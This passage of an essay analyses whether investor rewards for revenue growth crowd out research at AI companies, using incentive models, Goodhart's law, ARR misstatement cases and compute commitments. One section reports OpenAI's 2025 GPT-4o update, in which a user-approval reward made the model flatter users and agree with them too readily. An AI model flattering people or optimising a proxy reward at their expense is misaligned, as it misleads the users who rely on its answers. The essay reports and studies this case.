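3. Investors can measure growth more easily than progress, so they reward growth more.
4. Work on growth takes time, staff and computing power away from progress.

If all four are true, stronger rewards for growth will reduce progress. *But AI companies grow so fast*, an essay by a venture investor in AI companies, predicts that made-up growth benchmarks will kill some great products and "preclude the potential for durable value". The essay names no company where this has happened, so the prediction is supported only by the argument behind it.

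### Do founders pursue what investors reward?

Managers of listed companies have good reason to fear missing a profit forecast. According to *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, chief executives who just miss one earn about 7 percent less, and their companies' share returns are almost 1 percent lower. The study then models how this fear might distort managers' spending on research.

Founders have to sell new shares every year or two, though they have no quarterly forecasts to meet. Suppose a founder owns half of a company that needs $20 million. At a pre-money valuation of $80 million, the new investors get 20 percent of the company and the founder keeps 40 percent. At $180 million, they get 10 percent and the founder keeps 45 percent. If the company is later worth $1 billion, the higher valuation leaves the founder with $50 million more. Even a founder who never plans to sell their own shares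 therefore has a strong interest in whatever raises the price of the next round.

### Are time, staff and computing power really limited?

In any given week, growth and progress compete for the same chips and staff. A chip running a model for customers can't train the next model at the same time, and an engineer who spends the week on a demonstration for a big customer isn't doing research.

Over a year or two the limits are looser, because growth attracts money. "Raising money lets you choose your growth rate," Graham writes, and the same money can pay for research. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and uses 600 for research. To grow faster, it cuts research to 40 percent of its chips, and the growth lets it raise enough money to buy another 1,000. Research then gets 800 chips, a third more than before. If the new money had brought the total to only 1,200 chips, research would have got 480.

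Some things are harder to buy. A company can't double its founders' attention, and it may take years to hire good researchers.

Growth is easier to measure than progress, but measuring progress poorly doesn't by itself reduce it, because founders who care about the technology will work on it anyway if they have the time. The argument depends mostly on whether working on growth leaves them less time for the technology.

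### When one job contains several tasks

Economists have studied this problem in other jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, which the tests didn't cover. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may make more items of worse quality, or wear out the machines.

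In the version of their model closest to the teachers' case, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them. The best reward for the measured task is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. A higher value of either lowers the best reward, because workers want compensation when their pay depends on luck. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it.

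The dispute about teachers depends on the sign of C₁₂, which measures how doing more of one task changes the burden of doing more of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If it is negative, each task makes the other easier, and the employer should reward the measured task more than if it were the only task.

When tasks compete for a worker's effort, it can be best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contracts for home remodelling seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive, while commercial building contracts often include one. They explain that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, but a homeowner also depends on courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. In their model, a contractor with a bonus for speed puts all effort into speed, so a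 fixed fee works better. This assumes that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus.

A simpler version shows what this could mean for a start-up. The founder puts effort g into growth and p into progress. Each unit of work on growth brings a reward of a from investors, and each unit of progress brings b, which can include the founder's own interest in the technology. The effort costs the founder:

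(g² + p²)/2 + kgp

The number k lies between −1 and 1 and does the job of C₁₂. The founder chooses the g and p that make ag + bp minus this cost as large as possible, which requires a = g + kp and b = p + kg. Solving these two equations gives:

g = (a − kb)/(1 − k²)

p = (b − ka)/(1 − k²)

The table keeps b at 1 and raises the reward for growth from 1 to 1.8.

| Relation between the two kinds of work | Growth work, before and after | Progress, before and after |
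|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.73 | 0.67 → 0.13 |
| Neither affects the other (k = 0) | 1 → 1.8 | 1 → 1 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 2 → 3.07 | 2 → 2.53 |

The same increase in reward nearly ends progress in the top row and raises it by about a quarter in the bottom row. With k at 0.5, progress would stop once the reward for growth reached 2.

A fall in progress doesn't necessarily make the company worse off. In the top row, growth work rises by twice as much as progress falls. Leaving aside the founder's effort, the company loses only if a unit of progress is worth more than two units of growth work.

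The disagreement about rewarding growth is therefore largely about k, which nobody has measured for AI companies. It probably changes over a company's life. A company may learn a lot from its first 50 customers and very little from the 500 it adds after its first 5,000, even though it still has to serve those 500.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a reason to worry less about founders than about teachers. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. Strong rewards are safer for franchisees because they bear the loss if their restaurant's reputation is ruined. A founder who owns 40 percent of a company is in a similar position. The comparison is weaker for a founder who can sell shares in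 the next round, and it doesn't cover a hired sales chief who works on commission.

### Growth as a compass

Graham makes the best-known case that growth helps progress. He advises founders to pick a weekly growth rate and "just try to hit it". When deciding whether to attend a conference, hire a programmer or add a feature, they should do whatever gets them to the target. He argues that this turns a bewildering job into a single problem. It also makes founders look ahead, because after the pain of missing one target they will hire a programmer who can't help them for another month.

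His bolder claim is that a growth target can lead a company to a better idea. A company that keeps changing its plan to grow by 10 percent a week may end up in a different business from the one it started, but he writes that anything that grows so consistently is "almost certainly a better idea than you started with". He compares the target to evolutionary pressure.

Growth also helps because wider use exposes failures that tests miss. Suppose an AI agent for insurers fails on a type of claim that makes up one in 1,000 claims. A developer with 100 test claims has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one of that type, while a developer whose customers send 10,000 claims a month will see about ten.

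Tunguz notes in *We Are All Junior Talent Now* that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was up fourteenfold. That revenue pays for far more research than the company could afford before. It also gives Anthropic some freedom from investors, since a company that covers its own costs doesn't have to please them every year.

These are good arguments, but Graham's advice applies to fewer AI companies than it first seems. In a footnote, he excludes what he calls trickery, such as paying more for users than they will ever bring in, or releasing invitations gradually to produce a perfect growth curve. A company that loses money on every customer and has no realistic way to fix that would break this rule. He also exempts companies that can't launch during Y Combinator's three-month programme, such as one building a new database. A company that needs two years to train a new kind of model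 would be exempt for the same reason.

### The small hill

Graham admits that a weekly growth target could in theory leave a company at a local maximum, much as a walker in fog who always steps uphill may end up on a small hill beside a mountain. But he says that "in practice that never happens", because the target forces founders to act and most fairly good ideas are next to even better ones.

*Seeing Different Problems*, by the venture firm Resolute, disagrees. It argues that a product that suits a very small market can grow extremely fast at first, and that a founder who hits the growth target every week will see no need to ask how large the market is.

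Suppose a company starts with 10 customers, each paying $100 a month, in a market of only 2,000. It can grow by 7 percent a week for about 78 weeks before it runs out of new customers, at which point it takes in $2.4 million a year. A company in a market of 200,000 would have the same record for those 78 weeks.

Graham could reply that the first company would then move into a neighbouring market, as Facebook did after starting as a site for Harvard students. But he also warns, in another footnote, that a company's early users can have different needs from everyone else, so a product that evolves to suit them may not suit the larger market. Neither side offers data on how often companies get stuck. An easy precaution would be to estimate the number of possible customers before adopting a weekly target.

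### Does revenue come after value?

*Revenue Comes Second*, an essay from the same investor's newsletter as *But AI companies grow so fast*, argues that revenue used to be a lagging sign of value because it came after a company had done something new and important for its customers. Now many AI companies collect millions of dollars from trial budgets before they have proved anything, so their revenue can be a "false flag".

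The essay contrasts "number go up" machines with companies that run true-or-false experiments, which resemble Ries's tests of beliefs about customers. It argues that venture capital is best suited to funding these experiments.

Graham himself has described revenue as a lagging indicator. Futurelab quotes his view that Apple's revenue could keep rising for a long time after Steve Jobs, even if the company had lost its ability to create new products. He was talking about large companies, but in a new company, revenue can arrive before the progress that would make it last. An investor who treats revenue as a measure of progress could therefore notice too late that a large company has stopped progressing, or credit a new company with progress it hasn't yet made.

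Some of these writers still want companies to grow, but not by increasing revenue first. In *Rocket ships and tractors*, Evans says that a company whose user base is growing explosively should build something valuable and add revenue later. Evans argues that News Corp helped kill the social network MySpace by trying to make money too early. Following that advice is expensive for an AI company, because each new user adds to its computing bill.

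*But AI companies grow so fast* attributes some of the growth to the fact that many AI products do a whole job instead of giving a worker a better tool, which makes their value clearer to customers and lets companies charge much more. This is an important point in favor of the defenders of growth, because revenue and value rise together in these cases. The essay attributes the rest of the growth to thin or negative margins, unlimited budgets and creative accounting, and predicts that it will end badly for most companies that rely on these. But it doesn't estimate how much growth comes from each source.

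### Goodhart's law

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart was originally writing about monetary policy, and argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in AI investing.

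In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus luck, so choosing the companies with the highest scores also tends to favor lucky ones. Suppose the growth that start-ups can sustain averages 50 percent a year, and luck adds as much variation as real differences between companies do. If a company has just grown 150 percent, the best estimate of the growth it can sustain is then 100 percent. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure can avoid this problem entirely.

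In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a measure works in the ordinary range and fails beyond it. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Investors learned what fast growth means from software companies that doubled or tripled in a year and kept most of each sale as gross profit. A company that grows twentyfold on a 25 percent gross margin is outside that range.

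The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing what usually determines it, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades. A good product normally leads to both fast sales and loyal customers. If a company doubles its sales staff instead of improving its product, sales may rise without customers becoming more loyal.

In the adversarial variant, other people react to the measure to serve their own goals. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A founder who reports contracted ARR as ARR is doing something similar. So is a company that adds low-margin sales because investors value all revenue alike. Schreiber (2020) asks how much of the $200 million in revenue projected for Truepill, an online pharmacy, would come from prescription drugs with almost no margin. He calls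 the figure a vanity metric if most of it would.

Luck and extreme values can mislead an investor even if founders have never heard of the benchmark. Crowding out happens only when founders change their behavior, as they do in the causal and adversarial cases.

How much damage investors should expect depends on which version of Goodhart's law applies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If such gaps are too rare, pushing the measure further merely stops helping, but if they are common enough, the highest scores come mainly from the gap, and pursuing them can set back the goal.

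Very large gaps seem quite possible for start-ups, because a company that sells below cost can keep growing as long as it has money to lose. That makes the strong version of the argument plausible in a boom, when money is easy to raise. When money is scarce, these companies have to stop early, and a high growth rate becomes a more reliable sign.

### When managers forget the goal

So far the founder knows that growth only stands in for value. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied managers who lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. They coined "surrogation" for treating a measure as if it were the goal. For example, a manager who should be making customers happier might come to care only about the score on a satisfaction survey.

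They ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. They paid some participants according to a single measure of a strategic goal, and others according to several measures of the same goal. As they had predicted, surrogation was weaker when pay depended on several measures.

A growth target is a single measure with a very large reward, so the experiments suggest that founders are at risk of surrogation, which means treating the measure as the goal itself. Graham comes close to recommending this when he tells founders that hitting the target is all that matters in a given week. But founders have to remember what growth is for to follow his footnote about trickery.

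In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement* (2013), the same three researchers found that managers who had chosen the strategy themselves were less prone to surrogation, but that merely deliberating about it did not help. Founders nearly always choose their own strategy, so they may be less at risk than the people they hire. The danger would then grow as a company adds managers who know the strategy mostly through a metric. It's hard to know how far any of these experiments apply to someone who has spent years building a company.

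Defenders of targets reply that the fault is with the people who set them. *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, compares blaming a metric for bad management to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. That is a reasonable answer to surrogation, a mistake that a careful manager can try to avoid. It doesn't answer Holmstrom and Milgrom, because the worker in their model makes no mistake. A founder can fully understand the situation and still neglect research because growth is better rewarded.

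### How investors and companies reinforce each other

Aghion and Stein (2008) show in *Growth versus Margins* that investors may have good reason to keep rewarding growth even when they can see that founders are chasing it at the expense of something else, and that this gives managers good reason to keep chasing it.

The argument's main example is Amazon. In the company's report for 2001, Jeff Bezos described four years focused on growth, followed by almost two years focused on costs. Stock analysts changed their emphasis at about the same time. In February 1999, a Bear Stearns analyst wrote that gross margin mattered in ordinary retailing but not online. By March 2001, a Lehman Brothers analyst was writing that Amazon would clearly have to increase its gross margins.

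In the model, a manager divides effort between increasing sales and improving margins. Investors see both results but not the effort, and they judge the manager's ability from the results. If they believe the manager is working on sales, they learn more from the sales figures. Aghion and Stein compare this to judging a pupil who takes Spanish, where a teacher could learn nothing about her general ability from her poor French.

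When both strategies are equally profitable and investors expect growth, the paper's main figures imply that investors raise their forecast of next period's profit by 55 cents for every unexpected dollar from sales, but by only 10 cents for every unexpected dollar from margins. A manager who quietly switched to margins would earn the same profit today but fall short of investors' expectations for sales, and the share price would fall. So the manager stays with growth, as investors expected. If investors had expected work on margins instead, the manager would have stayed with margins for the same reason.

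The table shows how long a manager stays with one strategy as conditions change. A figure of 0.71 means work on growth has become 71 percent as profitable as work on margins. The final row applies the paper's equations to a case in which margins are harder to measure, with three times the random variation.

| Situation | Growth is abandoned below | Growth is adopted above |
|---|---|---|
| The manager ignores the share price | 1.00 | 1.00 |
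| The manager cares about it | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| The manager cares half as much again | 0.64 | 1.59 |
| Investors can follow only one measure at a time | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| Margins are harder to measure | 0.71 | 1.08 |

A manager who cares about the share price therefore pursues growth for too long and then switches abruptly to margins. In one simulation with shrinking demand, the company should start shifting effort from growth to margins in period 14. It waits until period 18, then shifts all its effort at once. The company then neglects growth so badly that it has to return to it before settling on margins for good.

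The final row is the most relevant to AI research because progress is harder to measure than margins. Investors are just as slow to let a company stop pursuing growth, but a company working on the other task switches to growth once growth becomes 8 percent more profitable, instead of 41 percent. If the model carries over to research, a company can switch to pursuing growth much more easily than it can switch back.

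There are two reasons to be cautious about applying Aghion and Stein's theory to AI start-ups. Better margins raise profit immediately, whereas research may take years to do so. Aghion and Stein also suggest that managers of private companies may care little about the current share price, though that fits a family business better than a start-up that has to sell shares every year or two. They knew of no direct test of their theory when they published it.

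They also suggest that investors may judge a whole category of companies by the same rule. If Amazon's prospects led investors to value online retailers by growth, other retailers might have had to pursue growth even when it suited them less. An AI company with a slow research plan may have the same problem if investors compare it with makers of coding tools.

A manager can't easily solve this problem by announcing a change of strategy. A manager who already knows that sales will be strong has a reason to announce a growth strategy whatever the company needs, so investors can't simply trust such announcements. Hiring a well-known cost-cutter is more convincing, but the new manager may know much less about the company than the one who leaves.

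### Investors who make their own winners

Investors can also produce the growth they then reward. *But AI companies grow so fast* describes a loop in which fast growth helps a company raise money and the company spends that money on more growth. According to the essay, this is normal in moderation, but with unlimited money it produces "growth without signal".

Suppose two start-ups have equally good products and $10 million of yearly revenue each, and both have to spend $2 on sales and discounts to add $1 of yearly revenue. A fund gives one $40 million to spend, and its revenue rises to $30 million. The other has only $10 million to spend and reaches $15 million. Investors in the next round see growth of 200 percent and 50 percent, and most will prefer the first company, even though it grew faster because it had more money to spend, not because its product was better.

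An investor could discover this by dividing each company's spending by the revenue it added, which gives $2 for both. That works only if the companies report their spending honestly and the costs of serving the new customers don't appear later.

The funded company may still become the better investment, because engineers and business customers prefer a company that looks likely to win. With network effects, an advantage that began with funding can become permanent.

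This also makes it harder to learn from the past. Some companies that grew fast may have become valuable because investors saw the growth and gave them money. The growth rate would then predict success partly because investors believed it did.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to reward growth less. An investor could set a minimum growth rate and then use other criteria to judge the companies that meet it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* recommends minimum targets because they give people less reason to push a measure beyond the point where it is useful.

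Where growth helps progress, however, weaker rewards reduce both. A minimum also discards information about the extreme cases that a venture fund depends on. One investor acting alone changes little, because the founder will soon need money from others who still want growth. Even removing the reward may not be enough. Roland Berger's *Making your numbers* describes later research in which people concentrated on a number once they knew somebody was collecting it, though there was no reward.

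A second approach is to reward progress as well. In the simple model with k at 0.5, raising the reward for growth to 1.8 cut progress from 0.67 to 0.13. Raising the reward for progress from 1 to 1.4 would bring it back to 0.67, and work on growth would still be more than twice its original level.

*Performance Measure Properties* (Van der Stede, Vargus and colleagues, 2007) found that car dealerships use several bonuses to balance a manager's tasks. They also decide some rewards, such as promotions, after the fact, which discourages managers from manipulating the figures. An investor can likewise judge at the end of the year whether growth came from a better product or from discounts.

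But a research team may have nothing to count that is comparable to a car dealership's sales and repairs. Rewarding a poor measure of progress mostly encourages people to raise their score on it. Judging progress after the fact requires founders to trust the investor, who may have a financial reason to be harsh. Manheim (2020) warns in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable, however carefully people design their measures.

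Investors can also release money in stages, after the kind of true-or-false test that *Revenue Comes Second* recommends. This gives a company a period in which growth doesn't matter. But the test then replaces growth as the target, and the company has the same temptation to meet it without making progress. A company whose experiment needs two more months may also run out of cash, or have to accept a low price from an investor who knows it has no alternative.

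Based on their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured work to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. An AI company could pay its sales staff by commission and its researchers by salary. It could also reserve a fixed share of its chips for research, so that sales staff couldn't take computing power from researchers to meet a quarterly target.

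Separating sales from research works best when salespeople and researchers have little to learn from each other. If customers are the main source of new ideas, researchers who never deal with them may spend their protected time on problems that customers don't have.

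## What happened in AI companies that pursued growth

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains how rewards for growth could reduce progress, but it can't show whether this has happened in AI. Finding out would require a record of what an AI company's staff stopped doing after its growth target changed, and nobody seems to have published one. The available evidence comes from companies that misstated their revenue, a chatbot update that OpenAI had to withdraw, computing contracts based on growth forecasts, and a study of when older start-ups began to hire salespeople. Growing sales have also allowed some AI companies to fund a great deal of research.

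### Revenue figures under pressure

Garfinkle (2025), in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’*, quotes an investor who says a few famous start-ups have put pressure on all the others to go "from zero to $100 million in X days". Six investors told her that founders were counting trials, one-off deals and contracts that had not yet started as recurring revenue. One of them met a defence start-up founder who claimed annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $325,000, and learned at their second meeting that the main deal was a two-week trial, though the founder had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying.

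Most of these investors are anonymous, and buyers of shares usually have reason to complain about sellers' figures. They are also describing pressure that investors themselves create. The economist Anton Korinek told Garfinkle that investors with too much money to spend are in effect asking founders for more ARR so that the investors can offer a higher valuation.

Cluely's founder and chief executive, Roy Lee, has admitted giving a false ARR figure. The company first marketed its AI assistant as a way to "cheat on everything", including exams and job interviews. In July 2025, Lee told TechCrunch that ARR had doubled in a week to $7 million. He retracted the claim on March 5, 2026 (Speak, 2026, *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits Lying About $7M Revenue Numbers Last Year*), and said the real figure was $5.2 million (Telecomlive, *Silicon Valley's hottest AI metric is also its least trusted*). If ARR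 had been $3.5 million a week earlier, as "doubled" implies, it had grown by about 49 percent, so overstating ARR by about a third roughly doubled the growth rate.

Lee said he had made up the number during an unexpected phone call. TechCrunch replied that Cluely's public relations representative had emailed to offer the interview, so the company evidently wanted the coverage. But the false figure can't have won Cluely its best-known investment, the $15 million that Kim, Torenberg and Lee (2025) discussed in *Building Cluely* before Lee made the claim. They attributed the company's success to videos that spread quickly online.

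Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to help customers build apps, misstated much larger sums. In March 2025 it confirmed that it had cut its revenue estimate for the second half of 2024 by about 25 percent and hired auditors, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025). Two months later it was insolvent, after raising more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft. DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse* gives the revised revenue figures, which the *Financial Times* took from provisional accounts that lenders had seen.

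| | 2023 revenue | 2024 revenue | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier figures | $180 million | $220 million | 22% |
| Revised figures | About $45 million | About $55 million | 22% |

The growth rate is the same in both rows because reporting four times the real revenue every year doesn't change the growth rate. An investor who checked only Builder.ai's growth between those two years would have missed the overstatement. Cash collection was a better indicator, because booked sales went uncollected for very long periods.

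It is hard to blame a growth target for Builder.ai's overestimated sales. Growth of 22 percent would have impressed few AI investors, and Builder.ai gave the $220 million forecast to lenders when it needed an emergency loan, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, also allegedly billed each other for similar amounts to inflate sales. VerSe's co-founder called the allegations "baseless and false", according to Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*. The article also reports that American prosecutors have subpoenaed Builder.ai's financial records.

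iLearningEngines, an AI training company, listed on Nasdaq in April 2024. In an indictment described in Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), prosecutors allege that money went to supposed customers and came back as revenue, and that the company falsely reported revenue of about $421 million. Its shares fell 54 percent after a critical report in August 2024, according to CFO Dive, and the company later went bankrupt. The charges have not been proven, but if they are true, the executives misled investors, lenders and auditors while preparing to list the company.

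Companies can also produce an impressive figure without lying, by annualising revenue from a short period. MiniMax, a listed Chinese model maker, announced ARR of more than $800 million in August 2026. TMTPost's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* reports that MiniMax's managers acknowledged multiplying one week's revenue by 52. MiniMax's recognised revenue for the first half of the year was $116.6 million, or about $233 million annualised. Its rival Zhipu published two figures, $1.6 billion based on all of August and more than $2 billion based on the last week. About two weeks later, Zhipu announced that it was raising roughly $5 billion.

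All these cases support the idea that founders pay attention to what investors reward. They are poor evidence that growth crowds out progress, because inflating or inventing a growth figure takes very little of an engineer's time.

### A chatbot that users liked too much

An OpenAI case is closer to the critics' argument because it involved the product itself. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that many complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

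*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong with the update. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some answers more than others, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results and user feedback. It decided to launch the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

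The *New York Times* reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that, according to employees, people who tried the flattering version of ChatGPT were more likely to come back daily. The newspaper also reported that the head of ChatGPT set a goal in October 2025 of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

That goal can't have caused the flattering update, which OpenAI released six months earlier. But it shows that OpenAI was managing ChatGPT partly by daily use, and in its own explanation of the update, the company blamed a closely related measure, users' immediate approval. Neither measure tracks revenue. Most people used ChatGPT without paying, so the update could have increased OpenAI's computing bill faster than its sales.

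Still, this is a well-documented example of a company improving a measure and making its product worse, as Goodhart's law would predict. It also gives some support to Graham's view that growth helps a company learn, because within three days ordinary users had exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed.

### Computing ordered for growth that hasn't happened yet

A model maker has to order computing power long before it knows how much its customers will use, so it commits money based on a forecast of growth. Anthropic's typical lead time is 12 to 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026).

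Suppose a company has $100 million in revenue and expects to triple it in each of the next two years. It signs contracts for computing worth 60 percent of its expected revenue, and it has to pay whether or not it uses the computing. The table compares the case where the growth comes on time with the case where the same growth comes a year late.

| | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | $180 million | $540 million |
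| Revenue if growth is on time | $300 million | $900 million |
| Left for all other costs | $120 million | $360 million |
| Revenue if growth is a year late | $100 million | $300 million |
| Left for all other costs | −$80 million | −$240 million |

In the second year of the late case, revenue triples, as the company had hoped. That is a growth rate of 200 percent, but the company is $240 million short before paying any staff.

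OpenAI's plans carry this risk on a much larger scale. It forecasts that revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or by about 77 percent a year, according to TMTPost's summary of a *Financial Times* report. Even with that growth, OpenAI expects a $278 billion deficit over those five years. If revenue stayed at $36 billion for one extra year and then followed the same path, the period would include a second $36 billion year instead of the $350 billion year, and total revenue would be $314 billion lower. Without spending cuts, the deficit would more than double, to $592 billion.

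That is close to a worst case, since OpenAI would spend less on computing if it had fewer customers, at least where its contracts allow it. But a delay is plausible, because OpenAI's revenue has recently been flat and below its own plan.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the danger of buying computing on the assumption that growth will continue. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If he bought $1 trillion of computing a year because he expected that growth to continue, and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune, 2026). Two years of tenfold growth would take revenue from $10 billion to $1 trillion, while fivefold growth would take it to $250 billion. The Decoder interpreted his comments as suggesting that OpenAI didn't understand the risks it was taking.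 Amodei is not a neutral judge of OpenAI, but his arithmetic applies to both companies.

Amodei therefore chose to risk having too little computing, and Anthropic ran short. Demand for its coding and office products surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Amodei later said that Anthropic grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which it had not planned for. In the third quarter it had to use expensive short-term computing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely for this reason.

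By November, Anthropic had committed to pay $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year of September 30, 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments average about $116 billion a year through 2030.

At October's run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic's revenue would cover the first year's computing bill and leave only $11 billion for everything else. If revenue then stayed flat, it would fall about $35 billion a year short on computing alone. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover that gap for roughly four years, or less after paying staff. So it can survive a delay of a year, unlike the company in Amodei's example. But to spend the same share of revenue on computing as in the third quarter, it would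 need revenue of about $200 billion a year, the top of its reported forecast for 2028.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to pay it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of computing deals in the October filing, of which Anthropic couldn't cancel $441 billion, or 70 percent. Kahn reports that customers' contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue at the end of June. That is roughly $1 of guaranteed revenue for every $41 of computing costs it can't cancel.

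Anthropic writes in its prospectus that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A founder with enough cash can ignore investors for a while, but Anthropic now needs growth to pay its suppliers, who are harder to ignore. This is the clearest evidence that expected growth shapes an AI company's decisions, though it doesn't show that research has suffered.

Overestimating demand can help research. Amodei has said that a company that overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of computing for research, while one that underestimates it is profitable but short of computing, according to Stellar Moments' summary of his February interview. In the late case above, the company would need only $180 million of its $540 million of computing to serve customers in the second year. Its researchers could use the rest if someone covered the loss. If growth came faster than expected,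 researchers and customers would compete for the same chips, as the critics fear. Anthropic was in that position for much of 2026, but it hasn't disclosed how much computing, if any, it moved from research to customers.

### Start-ups that hired salespeople early

*When Do Startups Scale?* (2024) is the largest study of what happens when start-ups rush to grow, though it isn't about AI companies. Saerom Lee and Daniel Kim used job advertisements from about 38,000 American start-ups. By scaling up, they meant that a company had stopped working out what to sell and started to build an organisation to sell it, and they dated this from its first advertisement for a manager or a salesperson.

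Start-ups that scaled within a year of their founding were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail than those that waited. If 25 of every 100 start-ups that waited failed, for example, 30 to 35 of every 100 that scaled early would. Lee and Kim found no sign that scaling early also brought a higher chance of a successful exit, which might have compensated a venture fund for the extra failures.

Lee and Kim think start-ups that scale early commit to an idea before testing it properly. As evidence, they found that early scaling was less strongly linked to failure among start-ups that used A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. This fits Ries's advice to test beliefs about customers before building much.

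The study can't establish that early hiring caused the failures, because start-ups weren't randomly assigned to hire early or wait. Founders who hire salespeople in their first year may be more overconfident or face more rivals, and either could make failure more likely regardless of when they hired. Lee and Kim compared similar companies as far as their data allowed, but job advertisements don't measure a founder's judgement. The advertisements also don't show why a company hired early, so investors' growth targets may have played no part in the decision.

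The companies predate the current AI boom. An AI start-up can now reach several million dollars of revenue with a handful of engineers and no sales staff, and would count as having waited under this measure. But if selling early is risky because the company hasn't yet learned what customers want, a start-up that raises money after nine months of sales has the same problem.

### Growth that paid for research

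Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence for the defenders of growth. According to Tully, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets. That left about $3.45 billion. Sacra reports that operating cash flow was $6.6 billion in the first nine months of the year, compared with minus $2 billion a year earlier.

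Anthropic achieved this while spending heavily on research. Kahn reports that it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half. That is about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries, because Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes, according to Sacra's figures.

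The table compares Anthropic with the two Chinese model makers, which also grew quickly in the first half of 2026. Gross profit here excludes training costs.

| | Revenue | Gross profit | Research spending | Gross profit as a share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion | $13.9 billion | $9.7 billion | 143% |
| Zhipu | 954 million yuan | 252 million yuan | 2,131 million yuan | 12% |
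| MiniMax | $116.6 million | $20.8 million | $296.9 million | 7% |

Anthropic's customers paid more than enough to cover its research costs, while investors funded nearly all the research at Zhipu and MiniMax. MiniMax still raised its research spending from $124.3 million to $296.9 million in a year while growing rapidly, but its adjusted loss doubled to $293 million.

Research that depends on investors' money is vulnerable when investors change their minds. Zhipu sold new shares at HK$1,588 in July 2026 and at HK$714 in September, so raising the same amount took about 2.2 times as many shares. Its revenue was still growing fast. TMTPost reports that the investment bank Jefferies raised its revenue forecasts for Zhipu that month but cut the multiple it applied to Zhipu's main business from 50 to 30 times ARR.

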